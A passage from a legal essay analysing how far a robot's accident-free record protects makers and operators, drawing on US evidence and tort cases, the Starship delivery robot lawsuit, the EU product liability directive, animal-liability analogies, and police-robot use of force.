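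A judge can also err by excluding a good safety record. Matthew Harold was drilling into a concrete ceiling when the bit jammed, and he fell off his ladder and broke two fingers. The drill's manufacturer, Black & Decker, offered as evidence a database of every call to its complaint line over 13 months and another of every claim filed against it over 12 years. The trial judge excluded both, and the jury awarded Harold about $490,000. In *Harold v. Black & Decker U.S., Inc.* (2008), the Third Circuit ordered a new trial because the jury should have heard this evidence. Black & Decker had sold thousands of drills that worked in the same way and, unlike Beloit, had kept track of complaints.

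### Robot logs as proof

A robot's logs can provide much better evidence than the memories of two mill workers. Tilley knew how many ladders it had sold but not how often people climbed them. A robot can record the time, place and software version of every encounter, and how hard its arm pressed.

A robot's safety log can also record near misses, which may hurt the company that keeps it. Suppose a log shows 20,000 encounters and no injuries, but also ten encounters in which the arm pressed on someone's hand with more than 140 newtons, the clamping limit for a hand. The arm would have exceeded the limit in 5 of every 10,000 encounters, and a jury might be more alarmed by that rate than reassured by the lack of injuries.

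A maker that has logs still needs a witness who would have known of accidents, because logs contain only what the sensors detect and the software saves. The maker should therefore also give patients and nurses a way to report injuries.

The requirement of substantially identical products is harder for a robot maker to meet. Courts have looked mainly at the part that allegedly caused the injury. Pak-Mor switched its compactor from a chain drive to a hydraulic one in 1961, but the change had little bearing on the danger to a worker on the running board. The Third Circuit noted another case in which a shotgun maker could not use its record because it had failed to show that all its guns had the same trigger mechanism. By this reasoning, the hospital robot's maker could still use its record after giving the robot a new map of the building, but might not be able to after retraining its controller,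 because it could not easily show that the arm still reacted to a pull in the same way. If a judge counted only the 2,000 encounters since the last retraining, the 95% limit would rise from 1.5 to 15 in 10,000.

Similar circumstances are harder to show when the situation is new. Adriana Serna fell on a path between a skating pond and a gazebo at a resort in New Hampshire, and the resort wanted to tell the jury that nobody had fallen there before. In *Serna v. Olde Jackson Village, Inc* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire agreed to allow this if the resort first showed that skaters had used the path in similarly icy conditions, how many had done so, and that it would have known if any of them had fallen. Evidence that visitors had walked the path when it was dry would not meet the first condition.

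For the hospital robot, the equivalent of ice is a patient grabbing the arm. The hospital would have to show that people had grabbed the arm before, how many had, and that it would have known if any of them had been hurt. At one grab in 50,000 encounters, the outpatient record would contain 0.4 grabs on average. A judge who followed *Serna* closely would probably not let the hospital use that record as evidence of how safely the arm responds to being grabbed.

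In a negligence case, the jury might still hear about the record, because a company can offer it to show what the company knew, even if it is weak evidence of how dangerous the product was. The Arizona Supreme Court thought an absence of reports was more relevant for this purpose, especially if the company had looked for accidents and found none. The hospital could say that it had heard of no problem with the arm, but the patient's lawyer would then ask whether anyone at the hospital had ever pulled on it.

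### Who holds the logs

The maker or operator usually holds a robot's logs, not the injured person. The family of the girl kicked in Xiangyang asked for the robot's logs but did not get them. The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes if one of these delivery robots* (2024) reports that in 2020 a Starship Technologies delivery robot ran into a woman's car and caused $2,600 in damage. She could not get the robot's video from the company.

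In the United States, an injured person who sues can demand relevant records from the defendant. Federal judges can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. But a robot may overwrite its logs before anyone thinks of suing, and the duty to preserve records does not require a company to create them.

Duties to record or report accidents depend on the kind of robot and where it works. American companies must report certain crashes of self-driving cars to the federal government, but that rule does not cover a robot arm in a hospital. Under a new European Union product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has made a plausible case. If the defendant refuses, the court will presume that the product is defective.

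Arizona's delivery-robot law requires operators to carry at least $100,000 in liability insurance, according to a summary by the Arizona State Senate. The Arizona Legislature's *§ 28-1224 — Operation requirements* (2026) requires the robots to yield to pedestrians, and its *28-1223. Operator* requires a human agent to be "capable of monitoring or exercising physical control" over the robot. The agent need only be able to do this, although news reports describe a duty to monitor actively. None of these three duties requires a company to save what its robot recorded.

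### The Arizona delivery robot

The parking attendant's lawsuit against Starship, reported in July 2026, shows how earlier events could count against a company. Trudy Perez was 73 and working at Arizona State University on 22 September 2023 when a Starship robot crossed in front of her. She alleges that it reversed into her as she walked behind it and knocked her to the ground. Her lawyers say she suffered a spinal fracture and lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). FOX 10 Phoenix reports that the suit also alleges that Starship was using the campus as a testing ground, and that an unnamed remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship blames Perez's negligence, pre-existing injuries and a third party, according to Carey's *Can You Believe It?* (2026).

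University police found video of the accident from two angles. *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023) includes an analyst's description of the footage. The robot moved forward about four feet, suddenly stopped and reversed to where it had started. When it set off again, Perez walked behind it, and it reversed and knocked her down. It then moved forward several feet and reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground. Some news reports said it hit her a second time, but the analyst wrote that it stopped before reaching her.

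The robot reversed abruptly three times in just over three minutes and hit someone once. A good log would record all three events, including the two that a list of injuries would leave out. Starship said in early 2024 that it had completed more than six million deliveries, so its logs could show how often its robots had reversed suddenly with a person close behind.

If Starship's robots had hit or narrowly missed people in this way before, and Starship knew, Perez could offer those events as evidence of notice, meaning that the company knew or should have known about the danger. The Arizona Supreme Court has observed that an event is easier to foresee if it has happened before. Courts that no longer require earlier incidents to recognise a duty of care still consider them. Press accounts of the suit do not report that Perez has alleged any earlier contacts with pedestrians, and she would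 have to show that any such contacts were similar. The 2020 collision with a car would help her little unless that robot had also reversed unexpectedly. Even the first reversal on the morning of the accident could have warned a remote operator only if one was watching.

The robot's data could also settle a disagreement about the cause. A Starship spokesperson said that the robot hit Perez "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle". Van Buhler saw a vehicle entering the garage when the robot first reversed, but none when it hit Perez. KYMA reports that Starship gave video from the robot to the police, but the police report records only that the company would contact the officer when the footage was available.

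A clean record would do little to help Starship on some of these points. Whether the robot yielded to a pedestrian that morning does not depend on how many others it had yielded to before. For her strict liability claim, Perez must prove both that the robot was defective and that the defect made it unreasonably dangerous. In a July case against Toyota, the Arizona Supreme Court (2026) confirmed that these are separate requirements. Safety history can be relevant to both, so Starship's delivery record might help it on this claim if the company could lay the evidentiary foundation.

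### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Courts sometimes reason in the opposite direction and infer carelessness from an accident. The rule is called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It dates from the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the people inside had done wrong, but the court held that carelessness could be inferred because barrels do not usually fall out of windows without it. An American claimant traditionally has to show that such accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled the cause of the injury, and that the claimant did not bring it about.

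Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that the old rule of res ipsa loquitur suits robots well because it lets a jury infer fault from circumstantial evidence. He is answering the many legal scholars who doubt that negligence law can cope with robots, because nobody could find the fault in millions of lines of software. Modern robots record their accidents in great detail, so a jury can judge what the machine did without knowing why the software did it.

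Casey's main example is what he calls the first robot accused of negligence. In December 2017, a self-driving car operated by Cruise began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour in San Francisco, then returned to its original lane. It clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap, and he fell and injured his shoulder. The police blamed Nilsson for overtaking unsafely. He sued General Motors, Cruise's parent company, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. A jury would need to know where the car and the motorcycle were at each moment to decide who was right, and the car's data could help show this.

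The argument works less well when a machine's bad behaviour does not imply bad engineering. A driver who swerves into a motorcyclist without looking has been careless, but a company may have taken every reasonable precaution and still have built a car that occasionally does the same thing. Casey's approach is easier to accept if the law judges the car as it would a human driver. A court that looks for carelessness by the company must also connect the car's behaviour to that carelessness.

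It may also be unknown whether a new kind of accident ordinarily involves negligence. Suppose one hospital in ten runs its robots carelessly, and careless operation injures someone in 1 out of 200 encounters. If careful operation injures someone in 1 out of 20,000, an injury raises the probability that the hospital was careless from 10% to about 92%. If careful operation injures someone in 1 out of 400, the probability rises only to 18%. People have long experience with barrels and warehouses, but they have very little experience with learned controllers on rehabilitation wards from which to estimate these rates.

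A long clean record can therefore help the injured person. If a company proves that its robots almost never hurt anyone when it runs them properly, an injury becomes stronger evidence that it did something wrong this time. The company can reply that the situation was new and that even a careful operator would have had the accident. But it would then concede that its record was not a fair sample of that situation, which is premise 2.

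Divided control can also make carelessness hard to prove. The hospital chose where its robot worked, the maker trained the controller, and the patient pulled on the arm, so the accident does not show whether the hospital or the maker was careless. The logs might, but only the maker's engineers may be able to interpret them, and a learned controller's log records what it sensed and did but not why it did it.

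Perez would find this requirement easier to meet, because Starship both made and operated the robot. Her difficulty would be showing that she did not cause the accident by walking behind it. The police video shows that she waited for it to pass first.

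## Liability for products, animals and employees

In a negligence case, the maker and the hospital can argue at several points that nobody could have foreseen the patient's injury. Under other rules, they can argue this at fewer points or not at all. A drinks company whose bottle explodes, a circus whose elephant panics and a supermarket whose attendant beats a customer may all have to pay for harm they had no particular reason to expect. So premise 6, that no one is liable, can be false even if premise 5 is true and no reasonable person would have expected the harm. What the patient has to prove also affects how much the 20,000 clean encounters help the maker and the hospital.

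### Product defects in American law

Many American courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under section 2, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. If a technician had fitted the hospital robot's gripper with a motor twice as strong as the design specified, the patient would have to prove only that the motor was wrong and that it caused the injury. The safety record of other robots of the same model would hardly help the maker, because they had the right motor.

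This rule applies less clearly to a learned controller. The patient could argue that the maker's specification required the gripper to release when someone pulls, and that the controller departed from it. The maker could answer that every robot of this model runs the same trained network, so the network is part of the design. The maker is probably right, but the parties could still dispute whether the design was defective.

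Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Jurors apply the risk-utility test, weighing the foreseeable danger that the alternative would have removed against its cost and any loss of usefulness. This calculation resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but the jury is judging a design sold to many customers, so the risk depends on where all the robots work.

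The earlier figures show how much this can matter. Over ten years, a $30,000 force limiter would prevent about $2,000 in injuries on a robot in an outpatient building and about $1 million on a robot in a rehabilitation ward. If a share w of the maker's robots work on wards, fitting the limiter to every robot pays for itself when

2,000 + 998,000w > 30,000

which means when w is above 2.8%. If only one robot in a hundred goes to a ward, the maker can argue that a limiter on every robot would cost more than it saved. The patient would reply that the maker could have sold a separate ward version with the limiter. A clean record from outpatient buildings supports the $2,000 figure but provides no evidence about the $1 million.

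Some states make it harder for makers to avoid liability. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California held that once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Dart v. Wiebe Manufacturing* (1985), the Arizona Supreme Court let juries judge a design with hindsight, by assuming that the maker knew of the danger and asking whether it would still have been reasonable to sell the product. Premise 5 is irrelevant to that test, although an Arizona statute gives makers a defence if the design matched the state of the art when they first sold the product.

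These rules apply to companies that sell products. American courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, so the patient would usually have to sue the hospital for negligence.

### The new European directive

EU member states must apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 moved that cutoff one day earlier.

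Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the directive's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before its articles, courts applying this test should consider what the public at large may expect and what the intended users need. A maker cannot make a defective product safe in law by listing its dangers, so a warning in the robot's manual would help the maker less than it would in a negligence claim.

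Foreseeability still matters in one respect, because courts consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". This includes understandable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration or the ordinary behaviour of children. A patient on a rehabilitation ward losing balance and grabbing the robot's arm would very likely count. The maker has to anticipate such actions, and its failure to foresee the robot's response does little to help it.

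Software counts as a product in its own right, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. If one company built the arm and another supplied a defective controller, the patient could claim the full amount from either. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects its safety. According to one recital, makers whose products can develop "unexpected behaviour" by design should still have to pay when that behaviour hurts someone. Recitals guide courts but are not binding as the articles are. Still, this one directly contradicts the step from premise 5 to premise 6.

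### Updates and continued learning

A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The European Union has removed this defence for defects caused by software under the maker's control, including faulty updates and a failure to supply updates needed for safety. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the maker retrained the hospital robot and the robot began to injure passers-by because of its new controller, the maker could not avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. The maker would not be liable for harm caused by a missing update if it had supplied the update and the hospital had failed to install it.

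A hospital that substantially modifies a robot without the maker's consent and then puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer. Retraining the controller on the hospital's own patients might count as a substantial modification. Moving an unchanged robot to another ward probably would not, because the definition concerns changes to the product.

The hospital's robot may still come under the old law. If it has already had 20,000 encounters by December 2026, it was on the market before the new directive applied. But the European Union treats a product as newly on the market once it is substantially modified, even if the change came from a software update or the product's own continuous learning. Unless product-safety rules set another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first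 risk assessment, and also alters or increases the danger. A maker that wanted to stay under the old law would therefore have to argue that the robot had not changed much, which is premise 3.

### Presumptions and the state of knowledge

The patient may not have to prove that the robot was defective. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use. The lawmakers give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A gripper that tightens on a patient's hand might also qualify.

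According to SKW Schwarz's *Physical AI and Humanoid Robots as a New Regulatory Reality* (2026), humanoid robots generally count as machinery, and from 20 January 2027 a new EU regulation will apply stricter requirements to safety-related AI functions in machinery.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, the patient need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as one source of such difficulty and add that claimants need not explain an AI system's inner workings to show that they face it. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions and could offer its clean record for that purpose, but a record that contains no grabs would be weak evidence against a claim about grabs.

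If one product is proven defective, a court can also find others from the same production series defective without examining each of them, but the maker cannot use a clean record in the same way to show that a product is not defective.

The maker's best remaining argument is that nobody could have discovered the defect. It has to prove this by the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, which means the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the maker itself knew. A clean record is not enough, because it shows only that nobody had found the defect. In the hospital's case, a morning of staged grabs with a dummy would have exposed the defect, so the defence would fail. The maker is also judged by knowledge that becomes accessible while the product is still under its control, so a maker that can still send updates has reason to follow new research.

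Member states may withdraw this defence. Finland has long excluded it and plans to keep doing so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

### How far member states have got

In about August 2026, Reed Smith found that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had written the directive into national law. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no progress that the firm knew of.

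According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Slovakia had also finished transposing the directive by late November, but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not. Bulgaria's draft would apply to products sold after 8 December even if parliament passes it after that date. The German parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the bill passed that week, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

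The delays matter because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. In a state that misses the deadline, a patient suing a private maker would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The United Kingdom has left the EU and kept its Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act's definition of a product does not include software, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), though the Law Commission is reviewing the Act. This matters most when someone supplies software separately. A robot arm is a product whatever software it runs, so the patient could still argue that the arm as a whole was defective.

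### Tame animals and wild ones

Animals are a useful comparison for robots because they also move on their own and can surprise the people in charge of them, although courts do not treat robots as animals. Judges have often had to decide whether an animal's gentle past should protect its owner from liability.

A clean record often protects the owner of a domestic animal from strict liability. Under section 23 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, the owner is strictly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its category, and that tendency caused the harm. If a dog has never shown aggression, its owner is therefore usually not strictly liable for its first bite, but may still be liable for negligence. Some states have changed this rule for dogs. In California, an owner is liable for the first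 bite whatever the dog's history.

A wild animal's gentle past does not protect its owner from liability. Section 22 imposes strict liability for animals from categories that people have not generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. The classic English case is *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957). Handlers were leading trained elephants past a booth when a small dog ran out barking. An elephant called Bullu went after the dog and knocked down the booth, injuring a woman inside. Mr Justice Devlin thought Bullu was no more dangerous than a cow, but he had to judge her by her species rather than her training and habits, so the circus was liable. He added that if an escaped tiger on someone's bed gave them a heart attack, it would not matter that the tiger was friendly.

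The Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules in England but kept the distinction between dangerous species and others. It also made keepers of ordinary animals liable for some behaviour that is normal only at particular times or in particular circumstances. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something terrified a group of horses at night, and they broke through their fence and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and seriously injured the driver. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, although they had not been careless about the fence. The majority reasoned that horses bolt only in particular circumstances, such as when something frightens them, and that the owners knew this. The dissenting judges thought that the Act should not cover behaviour that any normal horse would show in the same circumstances.

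The hospital robot resembles these horses because it was gentle when people walked past and reacted dangerously only when someone grabbed it. Under the reasoning in *Mirvahedy*, 20,000 calm encounters would not help the hospital if it knew how such robots react to a pull. But that knowledge would be required. The horses' owners knew that frightened horses bolt, while the hospital may have known only that learned controllers sometimes do unexpected things, which is probably too vague to count as knowledge of a particular characteristic. American horse owners would have a further defence under section 23, because bolting in fright is not abnormal for a horse.

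### Which kind of animal is a robot?

There is a good case for treating a learned robot like a domestic animal. People design and train it to work among other people, much as they breed and train dogs. It is useful, and strict liability from the first accident might discourage hospitals from buying it. Its owner may also learn more from observing how it behaves than from knowing its type.

The main argument for treating a robot like a wild animal is that people know little about how its type behaves. People have lived with dogs and horses for thousands of years and know roughly what each does when hurt or frightened. Nobody has comparable experience with learned controllers, and a robot's good behaviour so far may reveal little about how it will react to a new situation. A robot arm that can push with 700 newtons can also do much more damage than most dogs.

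Neither class suits every robot. A robot vacuum cleaner has little power to hurt anyone, so its owner could reasonably rely on its safety record. A strong robot arm on a rehabilitation ward is more like Bullu, who was docile and highly trained but could do great harm when something unusual happened. The English definition of a dangerous species depends partly on whether people commonly domesticate it in the British Isles, so an elephant can count as dangerous in London even though elephants are working animals in Burma. A court could similarly treat a type of robot as dangerous on a ward but not in a warehouse.

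A robot's clean record should also offer less protection from liability than an animal's, because robots of the same model may share a controller. One dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs, but if one of these robots injures a patient who grabs it, the maker has learned something about all of them. On this reasoning, if the operator of the humanoid that kicked a boy in Urumqi knew of an earlier kick by another robot with the same software, that kick would count against the operator under the domestic-animal rule.

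### Employees

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In 2008 an attendant at a Morrisons petrol station in Birmingham racially abused a customer, followed him to his car and beat him. In *Mohamud v WM Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket liable because the attack was closely enough connected with the attendant's job of dealing with customers. The claimant did not have to show that the company could have predicted the attack.

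If a nurse with a blameless 20-year record carelessly crushed a patient's hand, the hospital would have to pay, and the nurse's record would be no defence. Some American courts consider whether an employee's wrong was a foreseeable risk of the business, but they judge this by the kind of work, not the employee's past. Different rules apply to some claims against public employers over police use of force.

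The employee's past matters much more in a claim for negligent hiring, which concerns the employer's own carelessness. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), a man with convictions for violent crime got a job managing an apartment building and used his passkey to enter a tenant's home, where he raped her. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owners because they had not investigated him properly before giving him the key. A clean past would have helped them, since a reasonable check would have found nothing.

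The hospital's choice of robot can be criticized in a similar way. A sensible employer considers how relevant a reference is to the new job. The robot's record of twenty thousand encounters with outpatients is like a good reference for a nurse who has only worked at a reception desk. That reference is a reason to consider the nurse for the ward, but not to skip the training in how to catch a falling patient.

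Vicarious liability would suit the injured patient better, but it does not currently apply to the robot. It makes one person answer for a wrong that another person committed. A robot is not a legal person and has no duty of care to breach. Guerra, Parisi and Pi note in *Liability for Robots* (2021) that the European Parliament proposed a special legal status for autonomous robots in 2017, and that scholars have suggested letting robots hold assets as companies do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) instead recommends keeping AI within existing legal categories. Even if robots had legal status, courts would still have to decide what counts as a wrong by a robot.

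The hospital may therefore reduce its liability by replacing a nurse with a machine. A patient whose hand is crushed by a nurse has to prove only that the nurse was careless, while a patient injured the same way by a robot has to prove a product defect or carelessness by the maker, the hospital or its staff. In England, the hospital's non-delegable duty to its patients might partly reduce this difference.

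### The argument over strict liability

One way to close the rest of the gap would be to make someone strictly liable for all harm that robots cause. Supporters argue that patients cannot find the fault in a neural network, and that the companies profiting from robots can spread the cost of accidents through their prices. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* summarises the view of the legal scholar Borghetti, who thinks that fault is the wrong concept for algorithms and that a defect in an algorithm will usually be too hard to prove. It also cites Tjong Tjin Tai, another scholar, who argues for a statute that would make a robot's owner or user strictly liable. Under such a rule, a robot's clean record would not affect liability, though it might lower the owner's insurance premium.

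Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, gives three reasons against applying strict liability to all AI. First, AI activities differ too much in risk. An AI-enabled treadmill, for example, is far less dangerous than an AI demolition robot. Second, negligence and product liability are flexible and have coped with new technologies before. Lawmakers can write special rules for potential catastrophes, and insurance can cover most harm for which nobody is legally to blame. Third, no current theory of tort law justifies a separate system for harm from AI.

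The first reason is convincing, but it supports choosing carefully which robots strict liability covers. Strict liability could still apply to powerful arms used among frail patients. The strength of the second reason depends on what happens to people whose claims fail. If a maker and a hospital have both taken reasonable care and the robot has no defect, the patient gets compensation only if someone has bought suitable insurance. The third reason is a weaker objection to a rule based on physical danger, which could cover powerful machines whether or not they use AI.

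Strict liability also works poorly against companies that cannot pay. Economists describe a company's choice as spending an amount x on safety to minimise

x + p(x)h

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending and h is the harm. A company with assets y smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y instead and spends too little. Suppose a $30,000 safeguard would remove a 4% chance of a $5 million injury. It would prevent an expected loss of $200,000, but a start-up with $500,000 in assets would save only $20,000 and would do better financially without it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* therefore favours safety regulation before accidents happen. Compulsory insurance would help too, if the cover were high enough. Arizona's $100,000 minimum for delivery robots would pay only a fiftieth of this claim.

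Foreseeability can still matter under strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through old shafts that the mill owner did not know were connected to the mine. The House of Lords held him liable without proof that he had been careless. Later cases have limited the rule. As the UK Human Rights Blog explains, the type of harm must be foreseeable, though the way it happens need not be. The rule would not help the hospital patient, because it covers only dangerous things that escape from the defendant's land, and the robot never left the hospital.

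### Making the manufacturer pay for what remains

Guerra and colleagues propose a compromise called manufacturer residual liability. A robot's operator pays if the operator was negligent, and negligent victims bear their own loss. If neither was negligent, the manufacturer pays, even if it was not careless. Ordinary product law could still cover malfunctions, such as a bug that stops the robot from doing what its programmers intended.

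The proposal addresses what the paper calls design limitations, cases in which an unforeseen situation makes a robot behave badly. For example, a self-driving car may have no data showing that teenagers race on a particular street at weekends. The paper argues that conventional product law would not treat this missing information as a design defect. If manufacturers had to pay anyway, they would have a reason to build cars that learn about such places and send warnings to other cars.

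Suppose a maker has 1,000 robots on wards, all fitted with force limiters and used carefully, and each still injures one person per 20,000 encounters. At 1,000 encounters a year per robot and $20,000 per injury, the injuries cost $10 million over ten years. If nobody is liable, the maker saves no damages by preventing them. Under residual liability, it would gain by spending $2 million on research that halved the number of injuries. Prices would also come to reflect the expected cost of accidents, which would give hospitals a reason to buy safer robots and use the others less.

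Under this rule, a clean record might help the hospital show that it had been careful, in which case the maker would have to pay. If the hospital had been negligent, as it probably was in moving an untested robot to the ward, the hospital would pay and the maker's residual liability would disappear, even if the maker could have prevented the injury far more cheaply. Product liability would have to remain available for such cases.

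### The hospital robot under each rule

| Rule | What the patient must prove | Effect of the 20,000 clean encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Some help on what the defendants should have known, but little about grabs |
| Manufacturing defect (US) | This robot departed from its intended design and the departure caused the injury | No defence once the patient proves both |
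| Design defect, risk-utility test (US) | Usually, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Lowers the estimated risk among outpatients, not on the ward |
| Directive 2024/2853 (EU) | Defect, damage and causation, sometimes with the help of presumptions | Weak evidence against a defect; does not show that nobody could have discovered it |
| Domestic animal, by analogy | The keeper knew or had reason to know of an abnormal dangerous tendency | Strong protection until a warning sign appears |
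| *Mirvahedy*, by analogy | The keeper knew how such robots react in the particular circumstances | Little, if the keeper had that knowledge |
| Wild animal, by analogy | The robot belongs to a dangerous class and caused the harm | None |
| Vicarious liability | An employee committed a wrong in the course of work | None, but the rule does not cover wrongs by robots |
| Negligent hiring, by analogy | A reasonable check would have shown that the robot was unfit for the ward | Helps only as far as the old job resembled the new one |
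| *Rylands v Fletcher* | A dangerous thing escaped from land and caused a foreseeable type of harm | Little, and the rule does not apply inside the hospital |
| Manufacturer residual liability (proposed) | The robot caused the harm and neither the hospital nor the patient was negligent | May help clear the hospital, which leaves the maker to pay |

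## Force used by security and police robots

The hospital robot had no reason to use force on anyone, so any injury it caused was an accident. A robot that guards a warehouse or helps police make an arrest may have to block, hold or strike someone as part of its job. Its operator then has to consider whether the force is legally excessive, meaning more than the law allows in the circumstances. Engineering limits in newtons do not settle that question. A robot that gently pins an innocent shopper to a wall may stay within those limits while its operator breaks the law, and the force may be lawful if the robot breaks the wrist of someone about to stab a bystander.

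### One encounter at a time

American courts judge police force by a standard from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). In November 1984, Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, for orange juice. He saw the queue and hurried out again. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he left in. According to the Supreme Court's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's pleas for sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. Graham had done nothing wrong, and his foot was broken during the encounter.

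The Supreme Court held that the test is whether the force was objectively reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. The lower courts had considered whether the officers acted in good faith or maliciously. Judges and juries take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat to the officers or others, and whether they were resisting arrest or trying to escape.

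The officer's past record, good or bad, is not on that list, so an officer who has never hurt anyone can still use excessive force. The same would apply to a police robot. A record of 20,000 clean encounters might make it less likely that the robot would use too much force, but once a court knows what force it used and why, the record cannot make that force lawful.

Earlier events in the same encounter count when a court judges whether force was excessive. *Barnes v. Felix* concerned a fatal shooting at a traffic stop, and the lower courts had looked only at the two seconds before the officer fired. Justice Kagan (2025), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected that approach, and SCOTUSblog quotes her statement that the inquiry "has no time limit". The Court did not decide whether officers' own role in creating the danger counts against them. That could be the main issue in a case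 about a robot, because the worst decision may have been to send it in.

Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also generally bars either side from using an officer's character or past acts to prove that the officer behaved the same way on a particular occasion, because jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight. Past acts can still help to prove what someone knew or intended, and under *Graham*, jurors may consider signs of ill will when they decide whether to believe an officer's account. Rule 406 allows evidence of habit, a person's regular response to a specific situation.

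Rule 404 refers to a person's character, so a court would probably treat a robot's past as safety-history evidence instead. The distinction between character and habit is still useful. A controller with unchanged software may be more consistent than any human officer. If its logs showed 500 arrests in which someone pulled away and the arm let go every time, that would resemble a habit and would be good evidence of what it did the 501st time. A log of 20,000 encounters in which nobody resisted would be more like character evidence, because it would not show how the robot responds to resistance.

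### An officer with nothing to fear

Police get considerable latitude because their work is dangerous. The Court in *Graham* said judges should allow for split-second decisions in tense, fast-changing situations. In *Barnes*, Justice Kavanaugh and three colleagues wrote separately to emphasise how dangerous traffic stops are for officers, as Reason reports. Sending a robot to the car window instead of an officer would remove most of that danger.

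*Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, 2023) separates the rules that constrain police from the rules that give them powers. The constraints should usually apply to robots in full, since an unjustified detention harms a person just as much when a machine carries it out. The powers often should not apply to robots. For example, police may pat down a suspect for weapons to protect themselves, but a remotely operated robot does not need that protection. Officers may also have grounds to shoot back at someone who shoots at them, but a person who shoots at a robot has so far only damaged property.

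When a robot takes the officer's place, a court applying *Graham* has no threat to the officer to weigh, only threats to other people. A robot can also retreat, wait or keep filming with little downside, so its operator would find it harder to justify using force early. Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions* quotes the law professor Elizabeth Joh, who asks what "objectively reasonable" lethal force by a robot would look like. One workable test is what a reasonable operator would have done with the same camera images, the same time to decide and no personal danger.

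Robots would not necessarily use less force than human officers. Supporters argue that an operator who is not afraid can hold fire in ambiguous situations and use a Taser where an officer at the scene would need a gun. Isaacs and colleagues take this argument seriously but warn that operators may become more willing to use force against someone they see on a screen. Software making the decision cannot panic, but it can still mistake a phone for a gun, and Isaacs and colleagues know of no evidence that robots are better than people at telling whether someone is a threat.

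The Fourth Amendment does not cover pure accidents. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), police blocked a road with a lorry, and a fleeing driver crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that this was a seizure because the barrier stopped him, as the police had intended. If a patrol robot rolls into a bystander by mistake, nobody has used it to stop that person, so the bystander would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product law. If police send a robot to hold a suspect and it grips too hard, they intended the hold, so a court would probably apply *Graham*.

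### What the city should have known

An injured person who sues an individual officer must also overcome qualified immunity, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. This often requires an earlier decision on nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier case had established that police may not do this to a suspect who is lying down, but the court found that precedent insufficient. Under this approach, the first person a police robot hurts in some new way may lose simply because no court has considered a similar case.

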